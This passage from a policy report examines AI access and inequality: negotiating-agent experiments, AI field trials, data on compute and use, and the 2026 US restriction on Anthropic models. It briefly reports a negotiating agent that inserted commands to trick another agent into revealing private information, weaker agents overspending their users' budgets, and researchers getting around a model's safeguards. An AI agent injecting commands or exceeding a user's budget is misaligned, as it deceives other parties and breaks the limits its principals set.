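The average price was about $20, so a seller or buyer with the weaker agent lost roughly an eighth of a typical item's price. Some differences were much larger. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but those averages cover different goods, so the same-item figures are a better guide.

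The difference of two deals is proportionally larger than the difference in price, since participants averaged about 5.4 deals each in the real run. However, these may not have been extra deals for the market as a whole. The four runs produced 782 deals in total, so the three besides the real one averaged about 199. Two of those three included Haiku agents, so weaker agents did not obviously reduce the total number of deals. Opus agents may have reached the good offers first, in which case their advantage was largely positional, like the higher prices they charged.

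People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run. Anthropic worries that people with weaker agents in a real market might not realise they were worse off.

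A 17–11 split could easily be chance, but it could also mean that participants slightly noticed the disadvantage. A sample of 28 people is too small to tell. Participants may also have noticed and not cared, since they stood to lose only a few dollars of their employer's money to a colleague. But they saw the results of all four runs side by side. A customer in an ordinary market never sees what a better agent would have got, so a disadvantage of this size would be even harder to detect there.

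Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the AI, and some asked their agents to be nice because they would be dealing with colleagues. A landlord or an insurer would have more reason to exploit a weak agent. The prices come only from completed deals, so if Opus was better at finding promising buyers, the comparison exaggerates its skill at haggling. The evidence is still unusually good for an experiment of this kind, because the goods were real and their owners would have to accept the result.

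### When the stronger agent does not win

In September 2026, Anthropic tested the idea again under tighter control in *Project Swap* (2026). Staff in six offices each brought in a book to give away, and agents chatted briefly with the owners before trading the books. Anthropic then re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did.

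But the market's main weakness was that agents had too little information about the people they represented. Each participant had ranked ten books, and the agents put 61% of the possible pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a stronger model can't bargain for a book without information that its user wants it, so an agent's value depends partly on what its user tells it.

An older study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), simulated purchases of electronics, vehicles and property, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. All of these models are now obsolete. Weak buyers facing a strong seller paid between 1% and 2% more than a strong buyer would have. Weak sellers facing a strong buyer received 9.5% less on average, and the worst received 14% less. These are percentages of the price, so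 sellers would lose a larger percentage of their profit. If a car costs a dealer $18,000 and normally sells for $20,000, a 9.5% price cut removes $1,900 of the $2,000 profit.

Weak agents were also more likely to break their instructions by overspending. In the same simulations, the smaller Qwen model exceeded the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1. The problem was worst for buyers with small budgets, and households that can only afford a weak agent are also the least able to absorb the loss. Agents with large budgets, however, tended to settle early and get smaller discounts.

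*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), the largest recent comparison, complicates these findings. It ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew the demand for the product, and the two sides had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. Among OpenAI's models, the result was the same as Anthropic's. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a buyer using GPT-5.2 got 37.9% of the joint profit, while a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. On a contract with $1,000 of profit to divide, the weaker agent would cost its owner $27.

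When models from different companies negotiated, however, the more capable model did not reliably do better. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was one of the strongest models in the study, but as a seller it kept only 27% of the profit against other companies' best models, while Google's kept 48%. When Qwen models negotiated with each other, the buyer got 70% of the profit on average, compared with 40% when OpenAI's models did the same. Qwen3-Max was as capable as its rivals of finding a good contract, but its disposition as a seller was too generous. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) likewise found no consistent link between a model's size and its success in simulated markets.

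Across the experiments, weaker agents usually got worse terms than stronger agents from the same family, but the results don't support assuming that the agent with greater general ability will always win. A company choosing between suppliers would have to test their agents in the role it wants filled.

Liang and Xu also found a benefit from better models that does not depend on having a better model than the other side. When each of the three companies' best models negotiated with a copy of itself, the pairs captured 98.9% of the available profit on average, compared with 91.0% for the weakest group. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the best models never did. A fixed share of a larger profit is worth more, so even a country whose agents only matched those of its trading partners would gain something from better models.

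### The same agent in different hands

Two people with identical agents can still get different results. Liang and Xu describe an experiment by Imas and colleagues (2025) in which the model stayed the same but different people wrote its instructions. Differences between the people carried over into the deals, and delegation amplified those differences.

A competition at MIT tested this on a much larger scale. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, asked contestants to write and refine instructions for a negotiating agent, then set the agents against each other in more than 180,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan, the contestants came from more than 40 countries. The agents followed some classic principles of human negotiation, but also used tactics that work only on a machine. 凤凰网科技, a Chinese news outlet summarising a Financial Times report, describes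 one agent that tried to trick its opponent into revealing private information by inserting commands into the conversation.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that instructions matter less. In Project Deal, people who told their agents to bargain hard sold their goods for about $6 more, but they had also asked for about $26 more. After adjusting for the higher asking prices, the instruction had no clear effect. In the later book market, agents told to be ruthless did slightly better, while some cooperative agents accepted a book lower on their owner's list so that everyone would get one.

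These results may not conflict. Anthropic's employees gave a sentence or two of advice during a short interview, whereas the MIT contestants designed and tested a strategy. Knowing which settings change an agent's behaviour probably takes more skill than telling it to be tough. Liang and Xu found that one such setting, the cost an agent assigns to delay, affected how the profit was divided more than anything else they varied. Changing it is free, but the best value depends on the model and on whether the agent is buying or selling, so a firm with an expert on its staff could do much better than a rival with the same subscription.

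### Trials at work and in classrooms

The best-known study of AI at work, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), is now mostly of historical interest. It followed 5,172 customer-support workers, most of them in the Philippines, whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant used a version of GPT-3 and suggested replies while workers chatted with customers. Workers with access solved about 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled and least experienced improved by about 30%, while the best became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience without it. Apart from a small pilot, the company did not randomize who got the assistant first, so the study relies on comparing workers before and after they received it.

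In Kenya, AI had nearly the opposite effect on inequality. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 640 small-business owners a GPT-4 adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp, and gave the rest an ordinary business guide. The published version reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, and those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. If one shop had been making $100 a month and another $200, changes of that size would leave them at about $90 and $230, widening the gap between them from $100 to $140.

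The World Bank's trial in Nigeria had better results. De Simone and colleagues, in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), randomly offered some secondary-school pupils six weeks of after-school English lessons. In the lessons, pupils used Microsoft's Copilot, again running on GPT-4, with a teacher's guidance. Pupils who got the offer scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The Bank estimated that this equalled 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, a figure that is high partly because pupils there usually learn little in a year. Pupils at every level benefited, but girls and pupils who already had better marks gained the most. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of additional hours with a teacher.

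In Nairobi, the clinic chain Penda Health has since worked with OpenAI on an assistant, running on the newer model GPT-4o, that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and warns them about possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the assistant. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The result is encouraging, though OpenAI's involvement is a reason to want an independent repeat. The benefit to patients does not depend on other clinics lacking the assistant. Besides installing the software, Penda had to encourage its clinicians to pay attention to the warnings.

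### Why gaps narrowed or widened

The published Kenyan study helps explain why AI widened a gap there. Strong and weak business owners asked the adviser similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Suppose two owners have equal access to the same model, and it gives each of them ten suggestions. Five are good and raise profit by 3% each, and five are bad for their particular shops and lower it by 4% each. An owner who acts on only the five good ones gains 15%, while one who acts on two good ones and four bad ones loses 10%.

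A support worker has fewer choices to make than a shopkeeper. The assistant suggests a reply to a specific complaint, and the worker can see at once whether it makes sense and soon learns from the customer whether it worked. A shopkeeper deciding whether to add a new product may wait months to find out if the advice was good. The support assistant was also trained on conversations that included those of the company's best workers, so it gave beginners those workers' methods but offered experts little that was new.

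A reasonable explanation of these few studies is that AI tends to narrow gaps when it supplies the judgement that weaker users lack, and to widen them when users have to supply that judgement themselves, but this has not been established as a general rule. The Nigerian lessons fit the explanation only partly, since a teacher guided everyone and the stronger pupils still gained more.

Education is a further complication, because people learn by doing the work. In a trial published in 2025, Bastani and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4 for maths practice with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. They had relied on the chatbot instead of learning to solve the problems themselves. A version that gave hints designed by teachers raised practice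 scores even more and largely avoided the harm to exam scores. Both versions used the same model, so the difference came from the design of the tool.

A more recent American experiment found better results with ordinary chatbots. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and randomly allowed some to use AI. Students who could use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher on one a week later, both taken without AI. Those who had mainly asked for explanations kept their advantage, while the few who had the chatbot write for them lost it. However, the students chose how to use AI, and more diligent students, who would have remembered more anyway, may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

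In the Middlebury figures, about 30% of the students who were allowed to use AI did not use it. If permission alone had no effect on them, the students who did use AI must have gained about 10 points on average, compared with 7.2 for everyone who was allowed to. A government that treated every account holder as a user would therefore overestimate how many people had benefited and underestimate how much AI had helped those who used it.

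Experience can affect what people learn from AI at work, too. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones, and another in which developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library scored worse on a later test. But they also cite Cruces and colleagues (2026), who found that adults with less education kept some of their gains after they lost access to the AI, which suggests that people who aren't already skilled can learn from it too.

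Sharp and colleagues doubt that the levelling effect in customer support will persist as AI tools, which help a person do a job, give way to agents that run a whole process. They also expect technical skill to matter less as people learn to direct agents in ordinary language. That could help someone who struggles with software, but it would not have helped the Kenyan owners much, because they could already ask good questions and needed help choosing among the answers. An agent that carried out its own advice might choose better than a struggling owner, or it might make the same bad choice for thousands of shops at once.

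An account on a good model is only part of what people need from a scheme that aims at fairness. Giving everyone the Kenyan adviser would have equalised access but made incomes less equal. That trial did not test a remedy, but the lessons in Nigeria and the coaching at Penda suggest budgeting for teachers or trainers. People can't learn to use a tool they don't have, so unequal skill is not a reason to refuse access.

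### From individuals to countries

An experiment that gives AI to randomly chosen people measures how they do relative to the rest, which can be very different from what would happen if everyone had it. Suppose a town has 100 shops, each selling $100 of goods a day. Ten of them get an AI adviser and sell $115, but only by taking customers from the other 90, whose sales fall to about $98. Researchers comparing the two groups would measure a gain of about 17%, although the town sells no more than before. If all 100 shops had the adviser, the gain would disappear. A trial can also understate the benefit if owners share good advice with their neighbours, because the neighbours' sales rise too.

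Economists studying cash aid have found ways to measure its effects on people who don't receive it. In western Kenya, researchers varied the share of villages in each area that received money and found that households that got none also ended up spending more. A similar trial could give AI to every shop in some towns and to none in others. It would still miss effects that cross national borders, such as a country's exporters winning customers from a poorer neighbour.

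These trials were also short. The Kenyan business trial lasted five months, the Nigerian lessons six weeks and the Middlebury experiment about a week. A one-time 15% rise in a country's output would equal seven years of growth at 2%, but the growth rate afterwards might be the same as before. Long-run growth depends on whether people start new kinds of firms, retrain and invest, and none of the trials ran long enough to observe that. Participants also needed a working phone or computer and an internet connection, which many people in poor countries don't have.

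Finally, almost all the field trials compared some AI with none, but most governments no longer face that choice. A country that lost access to American frontier models in 2026 could still run open-weight models much better than the GPT-4 that the Kenyan shopkeepers used. It would lose only the frontier premium (the advantage of frontier models over open ones), which varies by use. Project Deal comes closest to measuring this kind of gap, but it measured only the effect on the price of second-hand bikes. A more useful trial would give some hospitals or software firms the leading closed model and others the best open one, and train staff in both groups the same way. It would follow them for several years, replacing each model as newer ones came out.

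## Data on which countries have and use AI

The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI computing power, but in mid-2026 it ranked only 21st for the share of working-age people who use AI. Researchers measure compute, models and use separately because a country may not use its machines much, or may rely on machines owned by others.

The data on use are mainly useful for assessing claims to access, because they help show who goes without AI and why. The data on models are more useful for judging whether AI is an ordinary commodity, since a good is interchangeable only if buyers have a close substitute for the best version.

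### Compute

*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports the latest estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The United States has acquired 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because export controls limit what it can buy and it relies on weaker chips. If both percentages cover the same chips, China's average chip has about half the power of the average chip elsewhere.

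Epoch could make this estimate because manufacturers package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, where customs records show what leaves the island. But smuggled chips may appear under the wrong country, and chips that Chinese firms make and package in China don't appear in Taiwan's records, so researchers have to estimate those separately. Customs records also can't show who uses a chip, since a data centre in Virginia may be processing queries from a bank in Brazil.

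The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* gives slightly different shares: 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. That leaves 5% for the rest of the world, including India, Japan and Africa. The two figures for China, 10% and 15%, differ enough to suggest that neither is precise, but both sources put the American share at around three quarters.

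Other counts are less useful for comparing countries. Epoch also lists the largest AI data centres, and Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that only three of the top 60 are in China. But the listed sites have only about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, so the list can miss much of the compute in a country that spreads its chips over many smaller buildings. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) maps data centres of every size and finds high counts in Canada, Russia, Australia and Brazil. This count gives a single hall the same weight as a giant campus, and there are no data for many African countries.

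It is expensive for a country to maintain its share of new AI computing power because the total is growing quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, if a country buys 1% of the new computing power this year and the same amount next year, its share will fall to 0.4%.

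### Models

Epoch keeps a database of 1,102 notable AI models, going back to 1950. In December 2026, Our World in Data, a research publication based in Oxford, noted that the seven models trained with the most computation all came from four American companies: OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimate, about 940 septillion calculations (a septillion is 1 followed by 24 zeros). Training computation has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If that continues, a government that matched this year's largest model would need more than four times as much computation to match next year's.

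Developers often don't publish these numbers. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch then estimates them, for example from what hardware a developer used and for how long. Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days on 100,000 chips, each capable of a quadrillion calculations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity. The total is about 350 septillion calculations. If the company actually used only 20%, the true total would be half that.

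About half of the models in the database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate of the computation used to train them. The absence of Anthropic and Chinese developers from the top seven therefore doesn't mean that they train smaller models. A developer with better methods can also train a more capable model with less computation.

One way to compare the results is to let people judge. On the website Arena, users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Stanford HAI reports a top score of 1,503 for an American model in 2026 and 1,464 for a Chinese one. On the usual scale for such ratings, the chance that the higher-rated model wins a vote is

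1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

A gap of 39 points gives the American model about a 56% chance of winning a user's vote. However, the votes will be close even when one model is far better at hard problems if most users ask things that both models can answer well. The comparison is also between countries rather than between open and closed models, since some Chinese models are closed.

### Use

Microsoft publishes the broadest estimate of AI use, which covers 147 economies. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimate that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17.8% in the first. The figure for the United States was 33.0%. อินโฟเควสท์'s *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026) gives 73.3% for the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% for Singapore and 13.4% for Thailand.

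AI use is spread far more evenly across countries than compute. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and about 18 times that share of its compute, but its rate of AI use is less than twice the world average. Nearly half of working-age people in France use AI, and they can rent what they need from companies whose machines are mostly in other countries.

Microsoft estimates each country's AI use, starting with anonymous data on what people do on devices that run its software. According to the *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025), it combines the share of those users who use AI, an estimate of how many people have desktop computers, and each country's ratio of mobile to desktop use. The result depends heavily on that ratio in countries where most people go online by phone, so the estimates are probably least reliable for poor countries. Our World in Data's *Estimated share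 of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) adds that coverage is weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

The measure also counts a student who asked one question in three months the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. It doesn't distinguish between using a frontier model and using an old free one.

Mollins, Descubes and colleagues (2026) measured chatbot use for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in *How people are using GenAI chatbots*. They estimated how many people visited the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, then divided by population. Across the countries they cover, average use rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% a year later. Their method leaves out AI that works inside other software, which matters more for companies than for consumers, and relies on one firm's estimates of web traffic.

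The two methods give similar figures for Singapore, a little over 60% around the start of 2026, but they disagree about growth. Mollins and colleagues found that use in Japan more than doubled during 2025, while Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports a 34% rise between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. The periods don't match exactly, but the difference is large enough to justify some scepticism about small quarterly changes in any country.

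AI companies can count users more precisely, but only their own. For its January index, Anthropic (2026) analysed use of Claude in November 2025, so its figures are now a year old. MIT Sloan ME's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide* describes the sample as a million conversations and a million records from software that calls Claude directly, all from a single week. India came second to the United States, with 5.8% of Claude use. To adjust for population, Anthropic divides a country's share of use by its share of working-age people, so a score of 1 means average use. India has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people, so its score is well below 1.

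OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that ChatGPT's user base is becoming more global, but its data cover individual accounts, not those that employers provide.

### Whether the gap in use is growing

Microsoft divides the world into a Global North of mostly rich countries and a Global South of mostly poorer ones, and warns that the gap between them is widening.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's rate ÷ South's rate |
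|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in percentage points has grown in every period, but the ratio has barely changed. Use in both groups has risen by about a quarter since early 2025, which added more percentage points in the North because it started higher. This pattern is common early in a technology's spread, but it can't continue indefinitely because no country's usage can exceed 100%.

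At its latest pace of 0.8 percentage points a quarter, the South would reach the North's present level in about four years. Coefficient Giving's growth model assumes a much longer lag of ten years, but starting to use a chatbot is far easier than automating an economy. The South's figure is also an average over very different countries. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found rates below 10% in parts of Sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, and a gap that widens sharply where income per head is below $20,000.

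### The frontier premium and four scenarios

The gap in use matters less if people in poorer countries can get nearly the same benefit from a cheap model. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that the strategy of middle powers should depend on how fast the best models improve and on the "frontier premium", which is how much better those models are than cheap alternatives. Middle powers here are countries with some international influence but less AI capacity than the United States or China.

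| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slower progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

If progress is slower and the premium is small, anyone can get a good model, and countries gain most by using it well. If progress is fast and the premium is small, powerful AI is still available to all, but a country that reorganises slowly may fall behind faster ones. If the premium is large, it matters who may use the best models, even if those models improve slowly.

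Chokepoint World is the worst scenario for a country without its own frontier developer. In it, one or a few companies build systems that others can't easily copy. These companies find ways to prevent *distillation*, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The United States then has the means and the motive to restrict the best systems, as it did briefly in June 2026. Winter-Levy and colleagues think some middle powers should find a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. They consider such leverage valuable in almost every scenario, which is probably right for the Netherlands, with its monopoly on advanced lithography machines, but Malawi has nothing comparable to withhold.

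They acknowledge that speed and the premium are connected, because a race that depends on huge amounts of compute could bring both rapid progress and a growing lead for the country with the most chips. The world may also move from one scenario to another. Waiting to find out has drawbacks, however. Taiwan invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone could be sure the investment would succeed.

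### How far open models trail

Raschka's comparison from early December puts the best open-weight model 93 days behind the closed ones, which suggests a fairly small premium for now. The lag is probably longer counting models the public can't use. Anthropic first offered its Mythos model to selected organisations and later extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, so everyone else's best alternative at that point was a weaker public model.

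It isn't clear whether the gap is growing. A single measurement can't show a trend, and even if the lag stayed at three months, the difference in ability would grow if progress sped up. America's share of new compute has averaged 72% since 2022 but rose to 78% in early 2026, which is a reason to expect a wider gap, since most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. Distillation and published research tend to narrow the gap because they let developers with less compute learn from those with more. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* treats the question as a central uncertainty for national strategies.

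The premium also depends on the task. Suppose a ministry translates 1,000 letters a day. A frontier model makes 20 mistakes and an open one makes 40, and a clerk can fix each for $2. The frontier model is then worth $40 a day more, and the ministry should use the open one if the frontier model costs over $40 a day extra. For a bank under attack, the premium may be far larger. Stanford FSI notes that many governments with ambitious AI plans have yet to work out which uses need frontier AI and which can rely on "good enough" AI.

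### Why African developers choose particular models

The highest-ranked AI model is not the best choice for some users. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes Sunflower, a multilingual language model from Uganda. Its developer built it on Qwen 3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller models cost about the same to train but need less compute to run. They also fit on a phone, and developers can train them for speech as well as text, which helps people who can't read well.

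A frontier model that runs only in a distant data centre can't do some of this, however much the user pays. For a farmer with a cheap phone and a poor connection, the frontier premium may even be negative.

Many African developers have turned to Chinese models, but Munga argues that they do so because of what China offers rather than a preference for China itself. American companies with closed models charge for each use and limit how far customers may adapt the models. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, people have published more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen, a Chinese model family, and 83,000 derived from Google's models. These counts measure how much developers experiment rather than how many people use the results, since a derived model may have a million users or none.

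Sunflower's developer switched model suppliers much as a buyer of an ordinary commodity would. This is good evidence that models are interchangeable for work like Sunflower's, but weaker evidence about jobs that only the largest models can do, because neither Qwen 3 nor Gemma was a frontier model.

### The UN panel's advice

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI published a short brief on 22 November 2026, just before a summit on AI safety in Barbados. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel concluded that countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own, and should choose based on the problem they want to solve. It noted that frontier models' effect on economy-wide productivity is still uncertain. Meanwhile, a country can benefit from narrower systems, such as a language model adapted at modest cost with rented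 compute and carefully chosen local data.

The panel considers data the most reusable investment and the most neglected. In the case of Sunflower, recordings of people speaking a Ugandan language can help train a model based on Qwen this year and one based on Gemma the next, while a subscription to either would leave the country with nothing once it expired.

The brief is more convincing about benefits than about danger. The panel suggests that countries can avoid many AI risks by taking this route while they prepare to participate more widely. That may be true of risks from a country's own systems, such as a frontier agent that misbehaves inside a ministry. But a country can't avoid attacks by foreigners with better models, and a translation system won't help it defend a power grid. The economic gains from frontier models are also uncertain and could be larger than the panel expects.

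### What holds people back when AI is cheap

In most countries, anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot for free, so price alone can't explain why five in six working-age people in the Global South don't use AI. Microsoft presents its figures for the first quarter of 2026 alongside three things a user needs.

| Share of people with | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
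| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Use of generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

The South has about 23 AI users for every 100 people with internet access. By a rough calculation, if internet access rose to the North's level and the newly connected people took up AI at the same rate, use in the South would rise from 15.4% to about 21%, closing nearly half of the gap. That is probably optimistic, because people without a connection tend to be poorer and less educated than those who have one.

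Even among people online, the rate of AI use is higher in the Global North, at about 31 per 100. Language is one likely reason. Microsoft's earlier report found that countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict.

Japan already had electricity, internet access and skilled users, so it shows what can happen when models improve in the local language. On a standard test of knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 50% of questions correctly in Japanese, 20 percentage points lower than in English. The gap fell to 9 points with GPT-4o, and on a harder test in 2025, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. Microsoft attributes part of the growth in Japan's AI use to such improvements. But over the same period, models also gained other features, such as image generation, and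 new government policies took effect, so it is unknown how much of the growth came from better Japanese.

Progress in Japanese may also be a poor guide to progress in smaller languages. The multilingual test that Microsoft cites covers 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, but not Lao or Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi. A model's average score could keep rising without the model getting any better at Lao or Chichewa.

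Institutions are harder to measure. The UN panel lists them, along with skills and workflows, among the factors that determine results whichever model a country chooses. For example, a clinic with a good model and a fast connection may leave the model switched off because there is no rule about who is responsible if a nurse follows the model's advice and the patient dies.

Some people also just don't want AI. Two thirds of working-age Americans didn't use it in the spring of 2026, although nearly all of them had electricity and most could have used a chatbot for free. A fair distribution doesn't require everyone to use AI, so a low rate of use is evidence of unfairness only if obstacles are stopping people who would otherwise use it.

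Giving every country the same models would therefore not equalise use, and even equal use would not bring equal benefits. In the Kenyan business trial, struggling owners did worse with the same adviser. For most people in the poorest countries, a claim to benefit from AI is probably a reason to spend on electricity, connections, local-language data and training before access to the newest frontier model. The case for frontier access is stronger for those countries' banks, security agencies and research laboratories, which are more likely to have the basics already.

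### Cheap questions and expensive agents

When people use AI to answer a single question, the data fit the claim that intelligence is becoming a cheap and substitutable good. Nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people use AI, often for free, and open models trail the leading models by only a few months. A person who wants help with a letter can choose among several models and may not notice a difference between them.

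A country where half the population occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe needs little compute, but a country needs a great deal if it wants agents to write its software and defend its networks, or if it wants to run open models on its own machines. Countries with these larger needs have many models to choose from but few sources of chips. If AI work continues to shift from chatbots to agents, the uneven distribution of compute will matter more than the fairly even distribution of users.

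## The 2026 restrictions on foreign access to American models

For 18 days in June 2026, the United States controlled foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, and for the first two weeks no customer in any country could use either. The case is mainly relevant to whether AI is an ordinary commodity, because it tests one way AI is said to differ from ordinary goods, which is that a supplier can withdraw it from every customer at once. The case can't show whether foreigners had a claim to the models, but anyone who thinks they did also has to decide how secure their access should be.

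### From 50 partners to a worldwide shutdown

In early April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Attackers could use such a model too, so Anthropic kept it from the public and limited its partners to defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

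By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June the company announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including India, France, Japan and South Korea, according to Free Press Journal. Anthropic looked for organisations where an attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is closer to allocation by need than by price, but it favours large countries and global software companies. An attack that cut off all electricity in a country of five million people would affect far fewer than 100 million.

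On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected Glasswing partners could use it. Three days later, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either version anywhere in the world. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

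Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, because the order restricting foreign access took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Its older models kept running. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the order as the first export control on specific AI models.

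### A disputed reason and an untested law

The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials feared that the model could help with cyberattacks. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

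In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the problem was narrow and that other public models had the same abilities. It argued that if such a narrow problem justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

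Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. One was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an American order to Anthropic could not affect. If so, the shutdown did little to stop attackers. But Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and Lutnick's letter did not explain the government's concern, so outsiders have heard the technical argument mostly from the company.

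The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet restricted every foreign national. Export law covers the transfer of technology, but a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights. American regulators had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June.

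In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). One department could therefore end foreign access worldwide by letter, without publishing its reasons. People who object to depending on another party's will care more about this power than about whether the security concern was sound.

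### The return of the models, and GPT-5.6

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) puts the number of organisations at more than 100. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

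The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 partners. The government had approved each one individually (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes this as a short-term step taken at the government's request, and says the process should not become the default because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders and partners abroad.

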